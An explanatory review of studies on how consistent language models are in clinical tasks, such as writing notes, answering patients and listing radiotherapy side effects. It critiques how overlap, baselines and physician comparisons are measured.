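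Shyr and colleagues changed the instructions rather than the record. They wrote five prompts, each asking for a different style of diagnostic reasoning, and tested them on 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 90 real rare-disease cases. Three models (ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and the very small Llama 3.2-1B) answered each question and case 100 times with each prompt at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 912,000 answers.

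The score for repeatability of meaning is the average similarity of all pairs of answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Software calculates similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. A raw similarity of 0.8 becomes a score of 0.9, and a raw similarity of 0 becomes 0.5, so high scores are less impressive than they look. A separate "internal" score measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. It is high when one token has most of the probability at most steps, and it doesn't directly compare one answer with another.

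Repeatability depended on the model, the prompt and the type of case. For example, asking ChatGPT-4 to reason with Bayesian probabilities made the meaning of its answers more repeatable on both data sets. Repeatability and reproducibility varied less on the rare-disease cases than on the exam questions. Shyr and colleagues suggest that a complex case may leave the model fewer plausible answers. They also suggest, less reassuringly, that the models may have used generic reasoning because these private cases were probably not in their training data. A generic answer can be stable because little in it depends on the patient.

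The link between consistency and accuracy could be tested only for ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions, where physicians had already marked its answers for an earlier study. With four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect diagnoses. With the "intuitive" prompt, which asked the model to work from associations between symptoms, signs and laboratory results, correct diagnoses had higher internal repeatability scores. Reproducibility across prompts had no significant link with accuracy.

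### Ten notes from one consultation

In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to everyday record-keeping. They had each of 12 models write a clinical note from transcripts of 112 role-played consultations, ten times per transcript, at temperature 0.

The strictest of the three measures was the percentage of the 45 possible pairs among the ten notes that had exactly the same text. The other two used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. One compared the notes with each other, and the other compared them with an expert's note, which the study used as its measure of correctness. The table gives the median scores for seven of the models.

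| Model | Identical pairs (%) | Same meaning across runs | Closeness to expert note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 100 | 100 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 80 | 100 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 35.6 | 98.4 | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 96.9 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 97.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 97.4 | 87.3 |

The 80% for Llama 3.1-70B corresponds to nine identical notes and one that differs. All 12 models scored above 96 for consistent meaning, including those that never wrote the same note twice. Llama 3.2-1B wrote the same note every time, but its notes were the furthest from the expert notes. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o came closest to the expert notes and typically produced no identical pairs.

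A wrong dose or a missing allergy changes only a few words in a long note, so it would probably lower BERTScore only slightly. The study therefore shows that the notes stayed broadly similar, but not that every run recorded the same clinical facts.

### When the advice changes

Xiao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems in early July 2026, then asked the same questions again in new conversations about ten days later. Clinicians who did not know which chatbot had answered compared each pair of answers. They counted a pair as consistent if both answers would lead the patient to do the same thing, even if the wording differed.

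| Pairs of answers (out of 150) | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically consistent | 141 (94.0%) | 134 (89.3%) | 127 (84.7%) |
| Meaningfully different | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Contradictory | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A meaningful difference, such as a different level of urgency or different advice about medicines, was one that could change what the patient did. Answers were contradictory if they gave opposite interpretations or incompatible recommendations. Xiao and colleagues separately counted 2, 5 and 8 pairs with a large change in urgency, for example from emergency care to staying at home.

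The average quality of the answers changed little. The share that was clinically acceptable went from 88.0% to 86.7% for ChatGPT-5.5, from 81.3% to 80.0% for Gemini and from 74.0% to 72.0% for Grok. A tester comparing only these averages would have missed the changes in advice to individual patients. Xiao and colleagues do not attribute the changes to random sampling alone, because of the gap between rounds and the hidden settings. A third of the questions described emergencies, far more than a chatbot would normally receive, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary use.

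### From a changed end marker to newer models

A tester can easily mistake ordinary variation for the effect of an edit, as an older study shows. In *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2024) gave three GPT models lists of genes and asked what the genes had in common. They ran every list twice at the lowest temperature setting, changing only the marker at the end of the prompt from `###` to `===`.

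The terms in the two answers overlapped by an average of 0.04 to 0.08 for GPT-3, 0.12 to 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 to 0.22 for GPT-4, depending on what the prompt said about the genes. Even at 0.22, two lists of equal length share only about a third of their terms.

Joachimiak and colleagues did not report a repeat with the marker unchanged, so their result does not establish that the models were extremely sensitive to punctuation. The same differences might have appeared anyway. Their software also saved each answer and reused it for an identical prompt, which may be why they altered the marker. This kind of storage should be off when measuring a repeat-run baseline, because otherwise the baseline will be 1 however much the model's output varies.

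Newer models seem more consistent, though the improvement is smaller than it looks from the raw scores. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5.5 read the records of patients awaiting knee replacement and list the cost issues a clinician should raise. They ran the same prompt three times for each of 24 patients. Experts had already defined 180 necessary items for these patients, and the runs covered 149, 151 and 150 of them, but the overlap between the items covered in any two runs was 0.81 to 0.82.

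Those scores count only items from the experts' list, so, like other fixed-list scores, they can be high by chance. Two random picks of 150 items from 180 would have an overlap of 0.71. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.40 when calculated from the counts for the first two runs. The gene study drew on more than 40,000 possible terms, so its chance overlap is close to zero. A study of 400 hospital cases with frontier models measured a repeat-run baseline of 0.64, so a tester still cannot assume that the baseline is close to 1.

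Ma and colleagues also found that only 126 of the 180 items, or 70%, appeared in all three runs. Another 45 appeared in one or two, and nine never appeared. The total was almost the same each time, but a clinician would have received a different checklist depending on the run.

### Subtracting the baseline

The simplest way to use the baseline is to subtract:

effect of the edit = overlap between repeat runs − overlap after the edit

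The same overlap score can indicate a large effect or almost none, depending on how much repeat runs on the unchanged record overlap. In the side-effect study, GPT-5.3's answers before and after an edit had an average overlap of 0.53. If repeat runs overlap by 0.95, the effect of the edit is the difference, 0.42. For lists of 25 items, the model would keep about 24 items between repeat runs but only 17 after the edit, so the edit would replace about seven more items than chance variation does. If repeat runs overlap by 0.55, the effect is 0.02, or less than half an item.

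The baseline must come from the same model, settings and scoring method as the comparison. If a tester merges synonyms in only one of them, subtracting the baseline from the comparison will partly measure the difference in scoring.

An edit can also change how variable the answers are. Suppose answers to the original record overlap by 0.50 with each other, answers to a more detailed record overlap by 0.90, and answers to different versions overlap by 0.60. Subtracting 0.60 from the original's baseline of 0.50 gives an effect of −0.10, as if answers to different versions were more alike than answers to the same version. Subtracting it from the average of the two baselines, 0.70, is better and gives an effect of 0.10.

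The same 0.10 difference in overlap can represent different numbers of items. For lists of 25, a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 means about 1.4 more replaced items, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 means about 2.2. Reporting both overlaps along with the difference lets readers calculate the number of items.

A fully deterministic model has a baseline overlap of exactly 1, so subtracting the overlap after an edit from the baseline attributes every change in the output to that edit. However, two outputs may have been so close to equally likely that any other edit would also have caused the switch between them. A control edit with no clinical meaning, such as a different end marker, can reveal this. If the overlap is 0.70 after the control edit and 0.65 after the real one, the clinical content of the real edit accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.35 drop.

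### Why one run of each version is not enough

If the model answers each version of the record once, the tester gets a single overlap score and no baseline for how much answers vary when the record stays the same. Two answers per version give a very rough baseline, which a single unusual answer can distort. Five answers per version give ten pairs within each version and 25 pairs across the two versions. Each answer appears in several pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the tester should base the margin of error on the number of records and runs rather than the number of pairs. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs and error bars for tests that use random sampling.

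More runs are also more likely to catch rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one run out of ten, the chance of missing it is 90% with a single run and 35% with ten. In the three runs by Ma and colleagues, what they classed as safety problems, such as invented facts or false reassurance about costs, occurred in three, four and three of the 24 cases. The safety classification changed between runs for three cases.

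Running the model several times on each version of the record also shows which items an edit affects. Suppose a model lists lymphoedema in nine of ten runs on the original record and in two of ten after an edit. This drop is easy to see when the tester counts each item separately, but one missing item hardly changes the overlap between two long lists, especially when other items vary at random.

If testers run all the original records on Monday and all the edited ones on Friday, a change in server load or an unannounced model update could look like an effect of the edit. Alternating the two versions spreads the effects of such changes across both.

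## An experiment that added one detail to the radiotherapy record

Seah and colleagues presented their side-effect study at the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning in June 2026. They ran seven models once on each version of each patient's record and concluded that a small change in documentation can substantially alter the side effects a model lists. The lists did change a great deal, but it is less clear how much of the change was a fault and how much came from the added detail.

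### Where the patients came from

All 21 patients are fictional. Eighteen come from a set of 50 cases that Palepu, Dhillon and colleagues published in *Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care* (2024). Three breast oncologists at Houston Methodist Hospital in Texas invented the cases to test how well a Google model could plan cancer treatment, and a fourth checked them for realism. Each case is a few lines of shorthand, such as "Had radiation post-mastectomy."

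The other three patients come from *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023). That study used 100 fictional cancer patients with questions for their doctors. The oncologist Danielle Bitterman wrote some examples, GPT-4 produced more in the same style, and Bitterman revised every one. She is also an author of the side-effect study, which put all 21 patients into the record format used by Chen and colleagues.

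The shorthand cases did not include everything that format required. Some lacked a medication list, a date for the last visit or any statement that earlier treatment was complete, so Seah and colleagues had GPT-5 add plausible entries. They checked that it had not introduced new cancer diagnoses or details about radiotherapy.

GPT-5 may have added a lot to the records. In the table of cases that Palepu and colleagues published, only six or seven of the 50 patients had clearly already received radiotherapy. Most of the other mentions are in the treatment plans that the oncologists recommended, for example "Surgery followed by radiation and endocrine therapy". To get 18 patients with a history of radiotherapy, someone must have rewritten many of those plans as completed treatment. These additions do not bias the comparison between the two versions of a record, because both versions contain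 them, but they do make the records tidier than real ones.

### The edit and the answer key

The edit names one of five kinds of radiotherapy: breast only, breast and nodes, chest wall, chest wall and nodes, or accelerated partial breast irradiation, which treats only the area around the removed tumour. A program inserted the name, in brackets, after the word "radiation". Each patient got one kind, but Seah and colleagues do not describe how they matched kinds to patients.

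How much information the edit adds depends on what else is in the record. Radiotherapy normally treats the breast after a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour, and the chest wall after a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast. One patient in the set by Palepu and colleagues had three or four cancerous lymph nodes, a right mastectomy and then radiation. An oncologist would guess that the radiation treated the chest wall and nodes, so the edit mostly confirms what her record already implies. It adds new information when a patient's record gives no details of surgery.

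The answer key lists the side effects of each kind of radiotherapy and labels each effect as short-term or long-term, and as common, uncommon, rare or extremely rare. Consent forms often have a similar layout. The Royal College of Radiologists' *breast cancer radiotherapy consent form* (2023), used in the UK, groups late effects by the share of patients who get them: at least 50%, 10% to 50%, less than 10%, and less than 1%.

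Seah and colleagues scored answers against the key for the corresponding kind of radiotherapy. That works for a specified profile, but a base profile doesn't name the kind, so a model could lose marks for leaving out an effect of nodal treatment when the record didn't mention the nodes.

### Prompts, models and marking

Each model received four prompts for each record:

- list the side effects of the patient's radiotherapy
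- list 20 to 30 of them
- pick the relevant ones from the clinicians' list of 31
- pick 20 to 30 from that list

Five of the models are small open ones from 2024: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3-Medium. The other two, o4-mini and GPT-5.3, are OpenAI models that the team used through Microsoft's Azure service. Every answer had a limit of 1,000 tokens.

A separate copy of o4-mini marked the answers by comparing each one with the key and returning the items that had the same clinical meaning as an entry in the key, even if the wording differed. A program then discarded any returned item that the tested model had not written. The researchers checked 30 examples by hand and agreed with the marker 96% of the time. o4-mini also marked its own answers. Given the 96% agreement, this probably made little difference, though the researchers do not report agreement for each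 model separately.

### What the models wrote without a list

The table gives the results for the plain free-form prompt. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Approximate items per answer | Overlap between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.47 (0.42–0.53) | 0.15 (0.13–0.16) | 78 | 0.21 (0.20–0.23) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.37 (0.31–0.44) | 0.37 (0.31–0.43) | 25 | 0.26 (0.24–0.29) |
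| Phi-3-Medium | 0.37 (0.33–0.43) | 0.64 (0.52–0.75) | 14 | 0.34 (0.28–0.40) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 (0.35–0.41) | 0.63 (0.57–0.69) | 15 | 0.44 (0.39–0.50) |
| o4-mini | 0.57 (0.55–0.60) | 0.79 (0.74–0.84) | 18 | 0.48 (0.45–0.50) |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.60 (0.58–0.62) | 0.79 (0.75–0.83) | 19 | 0.53 (0.50–0.56) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 (0.23–0.26) | 0.81 (0.76–0.87) | 8 | 0.68 (0.61–0.75) |

Seah and colleagues do not report how many items the models wrote, but recall and precision can be used to make a rough estimate. Both scores have the number of correct items as their numerator, so dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of items in the answer to items in the key. The estimates in the table assume a key of 25 effects, the midpoint of the 20 to 30 that apply to most patients. They are approximate because a ratio of two averages is not the same as the average of the ratios.

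List length affects how to interpret the overlap scores. Gemma has the highest overlap, but it listed only about eight items and missed three-quarters of the key. It kept six or seven of the eight after the edit. GPT-5.3 kept about 13 of its 19 items and replaced six.

LLaMA has the lowest overlap, and about 85% of what it wrote was wrong, with only about 12 of its 78 or so items correct. Seah and colleagues found that several models listed bladder inflammation and blood in the urine, which concern the wrong part of the body. With an overlap of 0.21, about 27 of LLaMA's items would appear in both answers, and these could include all 12 correct items or none of them. The score therefore mostly measures how much the wrong items changed, while it would be more useful for a patient to know whether the correct ones stayed in the answer.

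The intervals come from bootstrapping. A program draws 21 patients at random from the original 21, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It repeats this many times, and each interval covers the middle 95% of the averages. The intervals show how much the result depends on which patients happened to be in the study. They can't show how much a model's answers would vary between runs, because each model was run only once.

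The intervals may also be too narrow. Some of the cases by Palepu and colleagues are near copies of each other. Two describe a 41-year-old woman with an 8.2 cm tumour and differ only in two test results. If the 18 include such pairs, the study has fewer than 21 independent patients.

### Asking for 20 to 30 items

Seah and colleagues tried to stop models from leaving out side effects by asking for more of them, but this did not work. Precision fell for all seven models, by between 0.09 and 0.52, while recall changed by no more than 0.15 in either direction and fell for four of them.

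| Model | Precision | Recall | Approximate items per answer | Overlap between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.32 | over 100 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.27 | 68 | 0.36 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.16 | 0.38 | 59 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.59 | 0.64 | 27 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 25 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.29 | 0.28 | 24 | 0.63 |

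(The precision and recall figures here are the free-form scores plus the changes that Seah and colleagues report.)

When given a target length, GPT-5.3 seems to have added about six items, but its recall did not rise. It named about 15 of the 25 correct effects without a target length and 14 or 15 with one. Only o4-mini's recall rose much, from 0.57 to 0.64.

LLaMA, Qwen and Phi apparently exceeded the 30-item limit. If LLaMA had written 30 items with a precision of 0.06, fewer than two would have been correct, but its recall of 0.32 means at least six were. Its answers must therefore have been much longer than 30 items. Small models under greedy decoding sometimes repeat the same few lines, and these may have done so until they reached the 1,000-token limit.

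Overlap hardly changed for most models. Only Qwen's changed enough for the two intervals not to touch, rising from 0.26 to 0.36.

Gemma's answers grew from about eight items to about 24, and its precision dropped from 0.81 to 0.29, but its overlap fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. Two lists of 24 items with an overlap of 0.63 share 18 or 19 items. Only about seven items in each list were correct, so at least 11 of the shared items were wrong. Gemma therefore made largely the same mistakes whether or not the record named the area treated.

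### Picking from the clinicians' list

Accuracy improved sharply when the prompt included the 31 possible side effects.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Precision when asked for 20–30 | Recall when asked for 20–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
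| o4-mini | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

LLaMA's precision rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and GPT-5.3's recall rose from 0.60 to 0.87. GPT-5.3 could evidently pick out about seven correct effects that it had not written unprompted. Asking for 20 to 30 items also did much less harm with the list, and it nearly doubled Mistral's recall. Most entries on the list apply to most patients, so a model that has to name more of them will usually add correct ones, whereas without the list it has to come up with the extra items itself.

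These gains matter to anyone building such a tool, but they are weaker evidence that the model can judge individual patients. If 25 of the 31 entries are correct, GPT-5.3 picked about 24 entries. Picking 24 at random would give an average precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.77, not far below GPT-5.3's 0.90 and 0.87.

An even simpler strategy does just as well. Seah and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one score:

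F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-5.3 had an F1 of 0.88 and o4-mini 0.89 when they picked freely from the list. A program that copied all 31 entries for every patient would have a precision of 0.81, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89, assuming the average key has 25 effects. If the average is 22, the program's F1 would be 0.83, below both models. Either way, a clinic should compare a model's picks with the whole list before deciding it needs the model. The model can improve on the list only by leaving out entries that do not apply, and each patient has only a handful of those.

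Qwen's precision of 0.22 is the exception in the table. A precision that low means that Qwen repeated entries or wrote items that were not on the list, although Seah and colleagues call this "over-selection". The answer key had 25 items, and the scores imply that Qwen's answers had nearly 100. If Seah and colleagues counted repeated lines only once, as their definition of the output as a set suggests, more than 60 of those items came from outside the list. If they counted repeats separately, Qwen may have written out most of the list about three times. A form with tick boxes would have prevented either fault, because the software could reject anything not on the list.

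Qwen was also inconsistent without the target length. Its average F1 was 0.54, lower than both its average precision (0.63) and recall (0.70). That can happen only if precision was higher than recall for some patients, whose answers were short and accurate, and lower for others, whose answers were long and less accurate.

Seah and colleagues had good reason to leave fixed-list answers out of the overlap results, but their claim that curated lists improve robustness still needs a direct test. They could have tested it by counting the entries that each model added or dropped for each patient. For example, this would show whether GPT-5.3 ticked "lymphedema" more often when the record mentioned the nodes.

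### Common, rare and late effects

Seah and colleagues do not break overlap down by type of side effect, but they do so for recall.

Five of the seven models named a larger share of the short-term effects than of the long-term ones. Gemma, for instance, found 44% of the short-term effects and 29% of the long-term ones. The two OpenAI models found more of the long-term effects, with GPT-5.3 naming 69% of the short-term effects and 79% of the long-term ones, and o4-mini naming 70% and 82%. The line between short-term and long-term effects is partly a matter of convention. Radiotherapy UK's *Side effects during/soon after treatment (Early or ‘acute’ side effects)* has a middle category of "early-delayed" effects, which includes lung inflammation that starts between six weeks and six months after treatment.

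An effect's frequency made a bigger difference for the small models. Phi found 75% of common effects and 19% of extremely rare ones. GPT-5.3 varied much less, finding 82% of common effects, 83% of uncommon, 57% of rare and 72% of extremely rare ones. Many models missed rare effects such as pericarditis.

All these percentages are averages over the four prompts, two of which named every side effect. GPT-5.3's overall recall averaged 0.73 over all four prompts but was 0.60 with the plain free-form prompt. A doctor who just asks for the side effects should therefore expect more of them to be missed than these percentages suggest.

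### How much of the change was right

Seah and colleagues treat low overlap as a sign of unreliability, and warn that outputs may be inconsistent "even for identical patients". But the two versions give different information about the same patient. *Locoregional Treatment for Early-Stage Breast Cancer*, a medical review, reports that treating the lymph nodes brings more inflammation of the gullet and lungs, lymphoedema, heart damage, arm problems and thyroid problems than treating the breast alone. *Patient information*, a sheet from the Australian cancer protocol collection eviQ, links a sore throat to treatment of the nodes around the collarbone.

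The 31 entries give a rough idea of how far two correct answers should differ. Four depend mainly on whether the nodes are treated: lymphoedema, sore throat, an underactive thyroid and damage to the nerves that serve the arm. Eight others, such as nipple pain and breast swelling, can occur only if the patient has a breast. Lung inflammation and heart disease are more likely with nodal treatment but belong on the list with or without it. Sorting the entries this way, excluding partial breast irradiation, gives the following totals.

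| Area treated | Entries that apply |
|---|---|
| Breast and nodes | 31 |
| Breast only | 27 |
| Chest wall and nodes | 23 |
| Chest wall | 19 |

The totals are close to the 20 to 30 effects that Seah and colleagues give as typical, though an oncologist would quibble with some of the entries and the study's own key may divide them differently.

If a patient's record mentions a mastectomy but not the nodes, a careful answer to the base profile could include the four nodal effects as possibilities or leave them out. If the specified profile establishes whether those effects apply, the correct lists overlap by 19/23, or 0.83, when the answer has to change, and by 1 when it does not. After a lumpectomy, the lower figure is 27/31, or 0.87. The overlap between correct lists can be lower still if the base profile doesn't mention surgery. An answer that covered every possibility would have 31 entries,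 and only 19 would remain once "chest wall" was added to the record, for an overlap of 0.61.

Many of the source cases mention the type of surgery, so a perfect model would probably average 0.8 or more. Six of the seven models scored far below that. GPT-5.3 replaced about six of its 19 items. Adding all four nodal effects to a list of 17 would lower the overlap only to 0.81, and many patients would need a smaller change than that. Sensible use of the new detail therefore seems to explain only a small part of GPT-5.3's drop to 0.53.

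A more direct test would be to compare accuracy on the two versions, since a model that used the added detail well should have been more accurate for the specified profiles than for the base ones. Seah and colleagues had marked answers and a key for each kind of radiotherapy, but they report only one precision and one recall per model for each prompt. Separate figures for the two versions would show whether the changes brought the lists closer to the key.

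### How much of the change came from the edit

The five open models used greedy decoding, so a repeat run on the same machine should have given the same list, or nearly the same. The edit therefore caused the change in their lists, but its wording may have been responsible rather than its meaning. A control edit that adds words but no facts, such as "radiation (radiotherapy)", would have shown how much the lists change when only the wording does.

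The OpenAI models' results are harder to interpret because the models did not accept a temperature setting and each gave only one answer per prompt. Without repeated runs of the same prompt for comparison, an unknown share of GPT-5.3's changes could have appeared even with no edit to the record.

Unmerged synonyms could account for more of the drop. For GPT-5.3, two lists of 19 with 13 exact matches have an overlap of 13/25, or 0.52. If three of the six unmatched pairs were the same side effect under different names, the true overlap would be 16/22, or 0.73, which is close to what sensible changes alone might produce. Three synonyms in a list of 19 may be too many to expect, but nobody can rule it out from the published scores.

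The marking step had already matched each model's items to entries in the key, so the researchers could have solved this by comparing the matched entries for the two versions instead of the raw text. The comparison would ignore wrong items, which the researchers could score separately, and would show which correct warnings disappeared after the edit.

Given these gaps, the evidence for instability is strongest for LLaMA, Qwen and Phi. They used greedy decoding, and their overlap of 0.21 to 0.34 is too far below any plausible ideal for a few synonyms to explain the difference. Their answers were also the least accurate or the most uneven, so few hospitals would want to use them for this job. For GPT-5.3 and o4-mini, the more realistic candidates, the text of the lists changed by about a third, but the study doesn't establish why.

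### The stated limits and the case for the measure

Seah and colleagues acknowledge that 21 invented patients are too few to generalise from, and that they tested only one treatment for one cancer. Their edit is also artificial, because a real note would rarely put the treated area in brackets after "radiation". It might use an abbreviation, describe the treatment over several sentences, or leave the reader to infer the area from the surgery. They did not test whether a changed list would affect a consent form, a doctor's decision or a patient's health, and they present the experiment as a step to take before such studies.

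They also defend the overlap ratio because it can be measured directly and does not depend on a single definition of which side effects are relevant. Other sources on breast radiotherapy support this argument. They include side effects that are missing from the 31 entries Seah and colleagues took from their two hospitals' forms. The Royal College of Radiologists' consent form warns that a treated breast may not produce milk, and lists this among the effects to expect in at least half of patients. eviQ lists shoulder stiffness. A model that warned a young patient about breastfeeding would probably lose precision for it, although the warning is correct and may matter to her more than most of the others. The warning would count as overlap if it appeared in both lists, and the ratio would fall if the edit made it disappear.

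## Rewording tests that compare models with physicians

When a model answers differently after a researcher rewords a patient's message, the researcher has to show that the new wording did not change the medical facts. One way is to give both versions to doctors. If only the model's decisions change, the model is probably reacting to the wording. If the doctors' decisions change too, the rewrite may have altered something medically relevant.

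A doctor who has read the original record may recognise the reworded version and repeat the earlier answer, so different doctors should read the two versions. Doctors also disagree, so each version needs several readers. Recruiting that many doctors is expensive, which is probably one reason these studies ask for quick yes-or-no decisions.

Wording and presentation can also affect doctors' judgment. Birdwell et al. (1993), in *Evaluating Chest Pain*, randomly assigned 44 internists to three groups, two of which watched the same actress play a patient in a scripted interview. Her style of presentation changed how the doctors approached the diagnosis. *Words Matter*, an article on a training workshop, cites a 2018 experiment in which medical students and residents were less likely to recommend opioid painkillers for a patient with sickle cell disease if the description they read used biased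 language. A comparison with physicians can show that a model is more sensitive to wording than doctors are, but doctors may themselves be more sensitive than they should be.

Abinitha Gourabathina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led three studies that moved towards a full comparison of this kind.

### Nine edits that no doctor read

The first study, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), used a little over 200 patient messages. Some came from OncQA, a data set of fictional cancer patients by Chen and colleagues, and the rest came from a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions.

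A small language model made four of the edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound uncertain and making the language more colourful. Simple text rules made the other five: exclamation marks, capitals, lower case, extra spaces and typing errors in 3% of the characters.

Four models, including GPT-4, replied to each version three times. The smallest of the four, Llama-3-8B, then extracted three yes-or-no decisions from each reply: whether the patient should self-manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often decisions changed after an edit than between repeat runs of the original.

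| Edit | Self-management | Visit | Tests and referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Overall accuracy did not change, but some of the new answers were dangerous. On average, the edits made models wrongly switch to telling a patient to self-manage about 4 percentage points more often.

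The study measured errors against clinicians' answers to the original messages, which covered 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the forum posts. No clinician read the rewrites. In one rewrite, a patient on immunotherapy for melanoma writes "Oh god, I've developed a rash" instead of "I've developed a rash". A doctor might reasonably see more distress in the reworded message, so the results do not show whether the models were more sensitive to the rewording than doctors would have been.

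### Medical students read the rewrites

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, added human readers. They expanded 200 cases into 800 texts, and three people answered the same three questions about each text, giving 7,200 answers. The readers were 36 medical students, some in their first year, though the paper calls them clinicians. They agreed with each other modestly, with a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4.

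The students recommended self-management far more often than the four models did, by about 37 percentage points on average. Gourabathina and colleagues also concluded that edits to gender and style affected the models more than the students. That second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because of how they measured stability. They used mutual information, which is high when a reader's answers to the originals reveal a lot about the same reader's answers to the rewrites:

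MI = sum over a and b of P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the rewrite, and each is yes or no. A reader who gives almost every text the same answer scores low, even if no edit ever changes an answer. For example, a student who says "yes" to half of the texts and changes one answer in ten after an edit scores 0.37, using natural logarithms. A model that says "yes" to 98% of the texts and never changes an answer scores 0.10. On the cancer cases, the models recommended tests or referrals nearly 100% of the time, and three of the four almost never recommended self-management. Their low scores could therefore come from giving nearly every case the same answer rather than from changing answers after an edit.

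The paper's appendix suggests that colourful language changed the students' answers considerably. On the cancer cases, the students' majority answer on self-management matched the models' majority answer 38% of the time for the originals and 94% of the time for the colourful versions. Gourabathina and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to fewer recommendations to self-manage and more use of resources. The models almost never recommended self-management for the originals, so most of the change must have come from the students.

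MedPerturb also tested changes of format. Two AI agents turned each of 100 case descriptions into a conversation between doctor and patient, and GPT-4 summarised what the patient had said. When given the summaries, the students recommended self-management over 30% more and allocated about 20% fewer resources, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. If a summary left out a worrying symptom, the students may have responded correctly to what they read, and the change in their recommendations would show a flaw in the summary rather than in their judgment.

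### Ten physicians and five models

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the students with ten physicians, who averaged 12 years' experience. Five work in family medicine, two in internal medicine, and one each in emergency medicine, paediatrics and oncology.

The study, from September 2026, has 1,954 cases and 6,232 scenarios, each of which is one version of a case. The cases come from OncQA, the Reddit forum, a set of short clinical reasoning exercises, and a large collection of exam and dermatology questions. Three physicians read each of 2,454 scenarios, producing 7,356 annotations that each contain the three decisions from the earlier studies.

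GPT-4o wrote up to four new versions of each case. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, after a keyword filter excluded cases where sex might matter medically. The other two made the tone colourful or uncertain, but only in the forum posts and the OncQA messages, because the other cases contain no text by a patient. The colourful edits were milder than in the first study. For example, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". The uncertain edits added words such as "maybe" and "a bit".

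The tone edits in OncQA did not change the clinician's part of the record, so the study tests how a patient's tone affects a model but provides little evidence about the tone of a doctor's notes. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tests the effect of doctors' tone using pairs of neutral and stigmatising notes, some of which blame patients for not following treatment, and concludes that the stigmatising versions skew models' decisions.

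Five models answered each scenario three times, and the study used each model's majority answer. The answer key was the majority decision of the three physicians who read the original. GPT-4o matched it on 91.7% of decisions, compared with 90.5% for the clinicians. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B came within a percentage point of the clinicians. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 78.1% and MedGemma-27B 74.2%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84% to 85%, higher than either of these two models.

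The models erred more often by recommending too much care than too little. Most of them recommended unnecessary visits, tests or referrals more often than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse.

### How far the scores fell

Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.1 points and Qwen's by 15.9. The physicians' scores, which provide a baseline for those drops, also fell, by about 5 points, on the forum posts and OncQA messages.

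The scoring method could account for all of that 5-point fall. When physicians read an original, their own vote helps set the answer key, which raises their score, but the key for a rewrite comes from other people's votes. Suppose that on every question each physician independently gives the usual answer 87% of the time, whatever the wording. The physicians would average 88.7% when scored against a panel that includes them and 83.6% when scored against a different panel of three, so they would appear to lose about 5 points even though the edit had no effect on them.

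This strengthens the evidence against GPT-4o, because the model's answers were not used to set the answer key, so its drop cannot have the same cause. It also shows how hard it is to measure physicians' stability without a repeat-run baseline, which a second panel reading the unchanged originals would have provided.

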